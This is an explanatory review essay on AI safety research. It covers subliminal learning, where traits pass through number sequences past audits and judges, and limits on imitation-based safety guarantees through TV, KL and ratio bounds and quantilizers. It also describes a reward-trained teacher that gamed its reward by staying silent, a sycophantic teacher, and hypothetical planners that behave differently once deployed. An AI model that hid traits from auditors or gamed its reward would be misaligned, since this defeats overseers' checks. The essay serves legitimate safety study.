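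A tester who used only the default prompt would have found almost no interest in wolves in the model, even with more samples. Inspecting the training data wouldn't have helped either, because it contained only lists of three-digit numbers.

### Traits passed on through lists of numbers

Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

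1. Give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying, for example, that it loves pandas and thinks about them all the time.
2. Have it continue 30,000 number sequences. Discard answers that contain anything except correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000.
3. Train a "student", which starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt, on those 10,000 answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare it with a control student trained on numbers from a model that had no such prompt.

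Students often acquired the teacher's preference, and the effect was largest for politicians. A Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student, so the two students are at least 0.78 apart on that question. Qwen had refused to answer questions about politicians 20–25% of the time, and the same kind of training also made it refuse less often.

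The effect was almost absent in Ministral-8B, one of the three models tested, and some Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's animal. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on called LoRA. But Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, changed how they trained the student and produced the effect in models that had seemed immune, so a negative result may apply only to one training method.

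A student can also acquire a different trait from its teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that a teacher that favoured emerald could raise its student's probability of answering "green" more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, so an auditor who checks only for the trait they expect could miss what the student learned.

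### What tests can find in the numbers

The teacher's numbers must differ from ordinary ones in some way, because training on them would otherwise have no effect, as Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They report that Cloud and colleagues tried to find the trait by having language models judge the data and by showing a model examples of it, and that neither method worked.

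Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the panda-loving teacher's sequences from control sequences. Its AUROC was 0.53, which they consider too close to chance to be meaningful, but this may still reflect a real difference. If they tested the classifier on 3,000 sequences of each kind, 0.53 would be four standard errors above chance and would imply a distance of about 0.03.

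A test that uses the teacher's own model finds much more. Hu and colleagues measured how improbable the sequences were under a Qwen model with different system prompts. The average loss (lower means more probable) was 0.410 with the teacher's prompt and 0.516 with the default one. In theory, no other prompt fits the data better than the one that produced it, so they searched for the prompt with the lowest loss. In 18 of 20 runs, their method found a readable prompt that named the right animal. Another method, in which GPT-5.4-mini proposed prompts and received a score for each, never named it in 20 runs.

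Much of the signal may simply be how often the teacher uses each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the numbers in a teacher's lists with random draws from that teacher's distribution of first numbers, and small students trained on these lists still showed 40–92% of the original effect. This fits poorly with an earlier finding, cited by Hadley and Gultepe, that shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect. The experiments used different models, which may explain the conflict.

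A slight preference for some numbers in lists is the same kind of difference as a slight preference for the word "overall". It doesn't harm people who read the lists, but it can change how a model trained on them behaves.

Checking the finished student model doesn't always work either. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the outputs of a sycophantic teacher, one that tends to agree with users' false claims, but excluded words that signal agreement or correction. The students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, and four kinds of audit missed it in two model families.

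### Comparing decisions instead of prose

People can also fail to notice differences in conversation. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants talked to a person and a machine at the same time and tried to pick out the person. With suitable prompts, three AI systems passed for the person at least half the time. But a short chat seldom requires a decision with consequences, so researchers have also compared the choices that models and people make.

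*A Turing Test* (Mei, Xie and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people in six economic games that 88,595 people, mostly students, had played. In the dictator game, for example, a player decides how much of a sum of money to give someone else. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played each role 30 times, for imaginary money. The researchers then randomly drew one choice by the model and one by a person, and the choice more common among people won.

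GPT-4's choices won more often than a random person's in five of the eight roles, and on average. It lost in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it usually cooperated and people more often defected. When the models behaved differently from people, they were generally more generous and cooperative, so a difference in behaviour isn't necessarily dangerous.

This test can't show that a model behaves like people, because a model that always makes the most common human choice never loses. Suppose 40% of people give away half the money and the rest give various other amounts, while a model always gives half. The model wins or ties every time, but the distance between its choices and people's is 0.6. Mei and colleagues point out that a judge who knew how the model usually chooses would identify it. They also note that their human data comes from thousands of people, while their model data comes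 from one chatbot, whose choices may vary about as much as one person's.

Newer models' choices are similarly narrow. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, repeated five of the games with eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. Several did better than people on Mei and colleagues' test, but their choices clustered around the most common human answer.

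They also asked the models how a 10% change in income would affect a household's spending, and compared the answers with a survey of Americans. By KL divergence, the answers from six of the eight models were further from the survey responses than random picks from the seven possible answers would be.

The last comparison used real decisions by applicants for a call-centre job, who had chosen between standard office hours and a more flexible arrangement at various wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of applicants who preferred each job shifted gradually, while the language models tended to switch abruptly from always choosing one to always choosing the other. About 25–30% of the applicants seem to have chosen at random because they weren't paying attention. Most of the models showed almost no such inattention, which is another difference from people, but one that few employers would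 object to.

Other differences are more worrying. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cites experiments on moral decisions that measured omission bias, a preference for causing harm by doing nothing over causing it by acting. The bias was 45 percentage points in models and 5 in people, and training on human feedback had strengthened the models' biases.

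A model can also predict what people would do without behaving the same way. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tests how well models predict people's moves in games with several rounds. Claude Opus 5 had an average error of 17.7, compared with 21.7 for the much smaller Qwen3-4B. Neither model had to act on its predictions, so the scores don't measure whether either one behaves like a person.

### Tests that could separate style from conduct

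One approach is to rewrite the human and machine texts in a single style and train a new classifier on the results. Rewriting both collections with the same procedure can't increase the distance between them, so any difference the classifier finds was already in the original texts.

Sun and colleagues ran this test on five chatbots, comparing them with one another, not with people. Their classifier was still 91.4% accurate after the texts were paraphrased, 91.8% after they were translated into Chinese, and 58.1% after they were reduced to one-paragraph summaries. Random guessing would be 20% accurate. *StoryScope* and IdeaLens do something similar with human and machine texts, but use answers to questions about the plot or an outline instead of rewritten prose.

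Rewriting may also change the content. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers inferred older authors with stronger moral concerns after a language model had rewritten the texts. So if a classifier's accuracy falls after rewriting, the lost signal may have included content as well as style. A researcher could check for this by planting bad safety advice in one collection and seeing whether the classifier still finds it after rewriting.

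Another approach is to ignore the prose and record only consequential choices. The economic games do this, but the stakes are low and the models receive no real payment. For the email assistants, a company could give its staff and the model the same 1,000 situations in which they had made a mistake, and record how often each admitted it. If the staff did so 95% of the time and the model 90%, the gap would be more than four standard errors, so it would probably not be due to chance. However, 1,000 situations would still be too few to detect the leaked passwords.

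A researcher could also remove a model's style and check whether its safety behaviour changes. In a related experiment, Madl excluded a commercial name from a student model's training data, but the student still acquired a preference for it. Its probability of producing the name rose about 2,500-fold, to 0.40 on average.

For a finished model, a researcher could start with Anand and colleagues' method, which suppresses the assistant style by removing one direction from the activations. Their paper measured the effect on detection and writing quality, but not on safety. The researcher could then give the original and altered models the same dangerous requests and the same opportunities to hide a mistake. If both behaved the same way, the style that Pangram detects could be removed without changing that conduct, at least in that model. If the altered model behaved worse, the researcher would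 also need to remove random directions, as Anand and colleagues did, to rule out general damage to the model.

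## What does reliable detection imply for safety claims based on imitation?

Reliable detection refutes the claim that a system behaves exactly as people do, but most safety arguments based on imitation depend on weaker claims. Some require that the system be hardly more likely than a person to do something terrible, and others that it reason in a human way. A system could meet either condition even if a detector identified its text every time, and an undetectable system could fail both.

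### What has to match

In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses the simplest proposal, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. He imagines the user operating the AI by remote control to make sense of a person being in an AI's situation. The copycat's main attraction is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do, so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would. This holds only if all of its behaviour matches the user's.

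Michael Cohen's *Just Imitate Humans?* describes how developers might build such a system. They would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them videos and other material, and record everything they type. They would then train a program to predict the keystrokes and run many fast copies of it. Cohen asks whether enough copies could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

Cohen's later defence of imitation, written with Marcus Hutter, requires an imitator to match people only where the stakes are highest. Cohen and Hutter point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that gained such control and accepted human extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation.

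Jessica Taylor designed quantilizers to do better than people at some goal, so their overall behaviour differs from human behaviour. But they limit how much more often the system takes any action, including dangerous ones, than a person would.

*Cognitive Emulation* (2023), by the AI safety startup Conjecture, proposes building systems that reason the way people do, so that they are good at chess for the same reasons people are, and as safe as people for the same reasons. The systems would copy the logic of human thought rather than the neurons. As a test, they should be able to replace the people in a plan without drastically changing how the plan works. Language models don't qualify, since their logic is, as Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes it, entirely different from human thought. That paper proposes using them sparingly, as parts of a system whose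 steps people can read.

### What a small distance allows

Let P(E) be the probability that a person causes some event E, and Q(E) the probability that the system does. By the definition of total variation distance (TV),

Q(E) ≤ P(E) + TV.

Suppose a person would leak a customer's password in one reply in a million. An imitator at a distance of 0.01 could leak it in about 1% of its replies (0.000001 + 0.01), 10,000 times the human rate. The best possible detector would be only 50.5% accurate on single replies, so this imitator would look almost perfect.

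The leak rate would reach 1% only if leaks accounted for the whole distance. Accidental errors are unlikely to be concentrated in one kind of action, but training for reward can concentrate them. Cohen and colleagues consider a system that earns as much reward as it can while staying within a fixed total variation distance of a trusted person's behaviour. They prove that the system takes an action more often than the person does only if that action maximises reward. If a mistake in the reward makes leaking passwords the highest-reward action, extra leaks will account for the whole distance.

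A ratio bound protects rare events much better:

Q(E) ≤ c × P(E).

With c = 10, the system leaks at most one password in 100,000 replies. If the person would never leak one, the system wouldn't either.

KL divergence can work either way, because it depends on which distribution comes first. These are the highest leak rates that each guarantee allows (with KL divergence in natural-logarithm units, called nats):

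| Guarantee | Person leaks once in a million | Person never leaks |
|---|---|---|
| TV of 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| KL(person‖system) of 0.01 | 1% | 1% |
| KL(system‖person) of 0.01 | 0.16% | 0 |
| Ratio of 10 | 0.001% | 0 |

Training a model to predict people reduces KL(person‖system). This gives hardly more protection here than total variation distance, because KL(person‖system) heavily penalises a model for ruling out things people do, but only lightly for sometimes doing things people don't.

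### Quantilizers and the ratio bound

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises Taylor's method. It starts with a distribution D over possible actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they should serve the system's stated goal, then picks at random from the top share q, keeping the actions' relative probabilities. No action can then become more than 1/q times as likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the bound as

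Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

With q = 0.1, a person's leak rate of one in a million replies becomes at most one in 100,000, and it reaches that maximum only if every leak ranks in the top tenth. For the same reason, the expected harm from side effects is at most ten times the human level.

This system would still be easy to detect. All its actions come from the top tenth, where only 10% of human actions fall. A detector that flagged everything in the top tenth would catch every machine action and wrongly flag 10% of human ones, so it would be 95% accurate. The distance is 0.9, but no event is more than ten times as likely with the system as with a person.

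The method helps when a goal leaves something out. MIRI's example is a system that reduces cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other fatal illness. A maximiser might pick that plan every time if it scored best, but a quantilizer seldom picks it because people would rarely do it.

The bound weakens when the system makes a series of decisions. Suppose a dangerous plan has six steps, and a person takes each with probability 1/10, independently. The person completes the plan once in a million tries. If each step ranks highest at its stage, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 completes the plan every time, even though it is only 10 times as likely as the person to take each step. For a language model, a ratio of only 1.1 per token allows a 500-token reply to be more than 10²⁰ times as likely as it would be from a person, so a useful bound has to cover whole replies or plans. *Quantilal control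 for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step decisions, using a penalty in the reward.

Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on which effects the stated goal leaves out. If unstated harms could be unlimited but unstated benefits couldn't, some quantilizer gives the best guarantee. If both could be unlimited, only exact imitation gives any guarantee, because the enormous benefits of a person's actions might only just offset the harms, and any change in the proportions could upset that balance. In that case, even a harmless-looking difference found by a detector would void the guarantee.

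In Carey's experiments on three simulated tasks with faulty rewards, quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the reward. They clearly beat plain imitation on only one task, in which a robot had to hop forward, and did somewhat worse on the other two. These quantilizers learned from recorded examples, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers. That would matter for safety too, because if a learned model gives a 0.1% chance to something people never do, a quantilizer built on it could do that thing 1% of the time.

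### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator that tries never to overestimate how likely a person is to do something:

1. Keep many possible models of the person, weighted by how well they have predicted the person's choices.
2. Select the leading models. A setting, α, determines how many.
3. Give each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
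4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, ask the person to choose.

Suppose one leading model gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.5, never takes the third on its own, and asks for help the remaining 20% of the time.

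As long as the leading models include the correct one, the imitator can't choose an action on its own more often than the person would. When the imitator asks for help, which happens with probability θ, the person chooses instead. The total probability of any action is therefore at most 1 + θ times the person's, and since θ is at most 1, the ratio is at most 2. If a person would make some disastrous choice at most once in a million decisions, whatever the situation, the imitator would have at most a 1 in 500 chance of making it over 1,000 decisions.

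Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that, over the imitator's whole lifetime, KL(imitator‖person) grows no faster than t^(2/3), where t is the number of actions, so the average per action falls towards zero. This direction of KL divergence is the protective one because bounding it rules out events that only the imitator would cause, though it allows events that only the person would cause.

The upper limit on the probability of a bad event also covers events that result from a long series of actions, but it is far too weak to use. For a single choice between two actions, with half the initial weight on the correct model and α = 0.05, the formula gives a limit below 100% only if the person's probability of causing the event is below about 10⁻⁴³.

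The imitator asks for help less often over time. In a simulation of a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, it started with about half a million possible models of the agent. It asked for help about 487 times in roughly 12,300 requests, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

The theory assumes that the correct model of the person is in the imitator's collection, and the researchers admit this is often unrealistic. Someone also has to choose α without knowing how much initial weight the correct model has. The lifetime bounds also assume that the same action has the same effect whoever takes it. This assumption fails if customers know they are dealing with a machine and react differently to the same words.

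### Close to the imitator but far from the person

Cohen and colleagues show that when a model is trained for reward, keeping it close to an imitator of people may not keep it close to the people themselves. Suppose a person never leaks passwords, but the imitator is uncertain and gives a leak a probability of 0.5%. KL(person‖imitator) is then only 0.005 nats, so the imitator seems excellent. But a system that copies the imitator exactly has a KL divergence of 0 from the imitator and an infinite one from the person. If training allows a divergence of 1 nat from the imitator, the system could leak passwords 30% of the time.

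Total variation distances add up, so a system within 0.01 of an imitator that is itself within 0.01 of a person is within 0.02 of the person. That still permits a leak rate of about 2%.

Even an ideal imitator would leave such openings, according to the paper's main theorem. This imitator considers every computable explanation of a person's behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. A good explanation can be given an extra clause: if a particular unprecedented event occurs, start earning as much reward as possible. Both versions fit the past data equally well, because the clause has never applied. If the clause makes the explanation Δ bits longer, the altered version has about 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, so the imitator can't rule it out.

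A system trained for reward can wait for the event and then follow the altered version. This adds at most about Δ bits of KL penalty over the rest of its lifetime. If Δ is 20 (an invented figure) and the system takes 10,000 more actions, that is 0.002 bits per action. The limit is the same however safely the person behaved. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

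No real model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested the idea on an open base model, Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral played a student in a conversation, and a system trained for reward played the teacher, earning more when the student's replies sounded more positive. They capped the teacher's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the 256-token conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

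The teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Starting the silence used up much of the allowance, but continuing it used little, because Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence once a conversation had gone silent. In longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed the same or rose. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in 85% of comparisons, and better than the 20-nat teacher in 89%.

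A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who kept answering with silence, so this teacher was probably further from people than from Mixtral, though this conclusion rests on judgement rather than measurement. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, because the theorem relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple to describe, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

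The proposed remedy is to keep the system close to an imitator that asks for help. The imitator's probabilities never exceed those of the person it imitates, as long as the correct model is among the leading ones, so a limit on KL(system‖imitator) also limits KL(system‖person). But nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models.

### What detection refutes

If a detector can tell a system's text from its user's, the system doesn't imitate its user as a copycat is supposed to, for that kind of text. Detecting the text of today's chatbots shows that they aren't copycats, but it doesn't show that a copycat is impossible, because developers don't train chatbots only to imitate. Researchers ran a fairer test when they prompted and fine-tuned open models to imitate social media users, and new classifiers could still recognise the models' replies.

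Cohen and Hutter describe indistinguishability from humans as a safe target for training. Their argument can still hold if an imitator falls slightly short of that target, since a model that overuses "overall" is still far from one that would take over the world. But they don't state how close to humans an imitator has to be, and the leak example shows that a small total variation distance wouldn't be enough.

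Being hard to detect can also be the wrong target, as Christiano shows with a robot that learns to stack blocks. A person succeeds in three seconds 95% of the time and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to succeed, but it can fail just as a person does. On many measures, he argues, its best imitation is to fail every time. KL(robot‖person) is about 3 nats if the robot always fails, but infinite if it ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. Total variation distance doesn't favour the useful robot either, since always failing and stacking slowly 95% of the time are both 0.95 from the person. In *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replies that an imitator will still learn everything it is able to learn, and that wanting it to just solve the task is wishing for a different kind of safe AI.

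Detection sets a minimum for c if Q(E) ≤ c × P(E) must hold for every event E. The distance then can't exceed 1 − 1/c, so the distance of 0.97 implied by Gemini 4 Carbon's verdicts requires c to be at least 33 for those documents. But a safety claim needs the bound only for harmful events, and the verdicts could depend entirely on harmless ones. Testing the claim requires counting the harmful events.

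Detection counts against a claim of human-like reasoning only if the detected features come from the reasoning, which an excess of "delve" does not. The language models switched abruptly between two jobs as wages changed, which is better evidence that they decide differently from people. Even so, a system can make human-like choices through a process unlike human reasoning, or reason as people do and still write stilted prose. Conjecture's proposal depends on people being able to inspect the reasoning steps directly.

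A detector's failure supports these claims only if the sample is large enough to contain the feared event (about 300,000 replies if the model leaks a password once in 100,000) and includes whatever would trigger it.

### Would a faithful imitation be safe?

Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that an imitator could learn human planning slightly wrong. For example, people might plan only a limited distance ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit and becomes dangerous. In the discussion of his post, Cohen replies that people's recorded behaviour contains no attempts to take over the world, so the data would quickly rule out any explanation that predicts such attempts. A commenter answers that a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits, and would be dangerous in between.

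Cohen and Hutter add that a predictor has to fit all its data, and that an explanation in which someone acts like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few would be needlessly complicated. This is compatible with the theorem about new events. With a 20-bit clause, the ideal imitator gives the switch a chance of only about one in a million, so it would rarely make the switch by itself. Training for reward makes the switch more likely. Their defence therefore covers pure imitators but not chatbots trained for reward.

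Cohen and Hutter also answer the worry that a network could contain a planner with its own goals, which imitates people during training and stops once the system is in use. They argue that during training, such a planner would only approve the output of the part of the network that does the imitating, so training would probably replace it with something that improves the predictions. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive.

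Other critics think even a perfect imitation could be dangerous. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, some commenters object that people aren't safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, so imitations of them wouldn't be either. Running many fast copies of someone is an unusual circumstance. Even a mistake that a person makes once in a million decisions would also become frequent if the copies made enough decisions.

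Cohen expects that operators could keep control of such copies by giving them tasks that people can do and rewarding them as they would people. He also argues that a small error in copying someone's values is very different from indifference to human life. Conjecture argues for staying within the human range of abilities because we have long experience of where human thinking works acceptably and how to limit the damage when it doesn't. It doesn't assume that people are inherently safe, or that human thinking would stay reliable under extreme self-improvement.

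Keeping a system close to human behavior for safety also limits what it can achieve. *When to use quantilization* describes pure imitation as theoretically safe but predicts that it would produce only faster human thinking, not better thinking. Safe imitators may also arrive too late. One commenter on Cohen's post points out that an imitator has to reproduce even irrelevant human quirks, such as mistakes caused by physiology, while a system trained for reward can ignore them and might become dangerous first. Cohen replies that taking over the world would also require an accurate model of how people think strategically.
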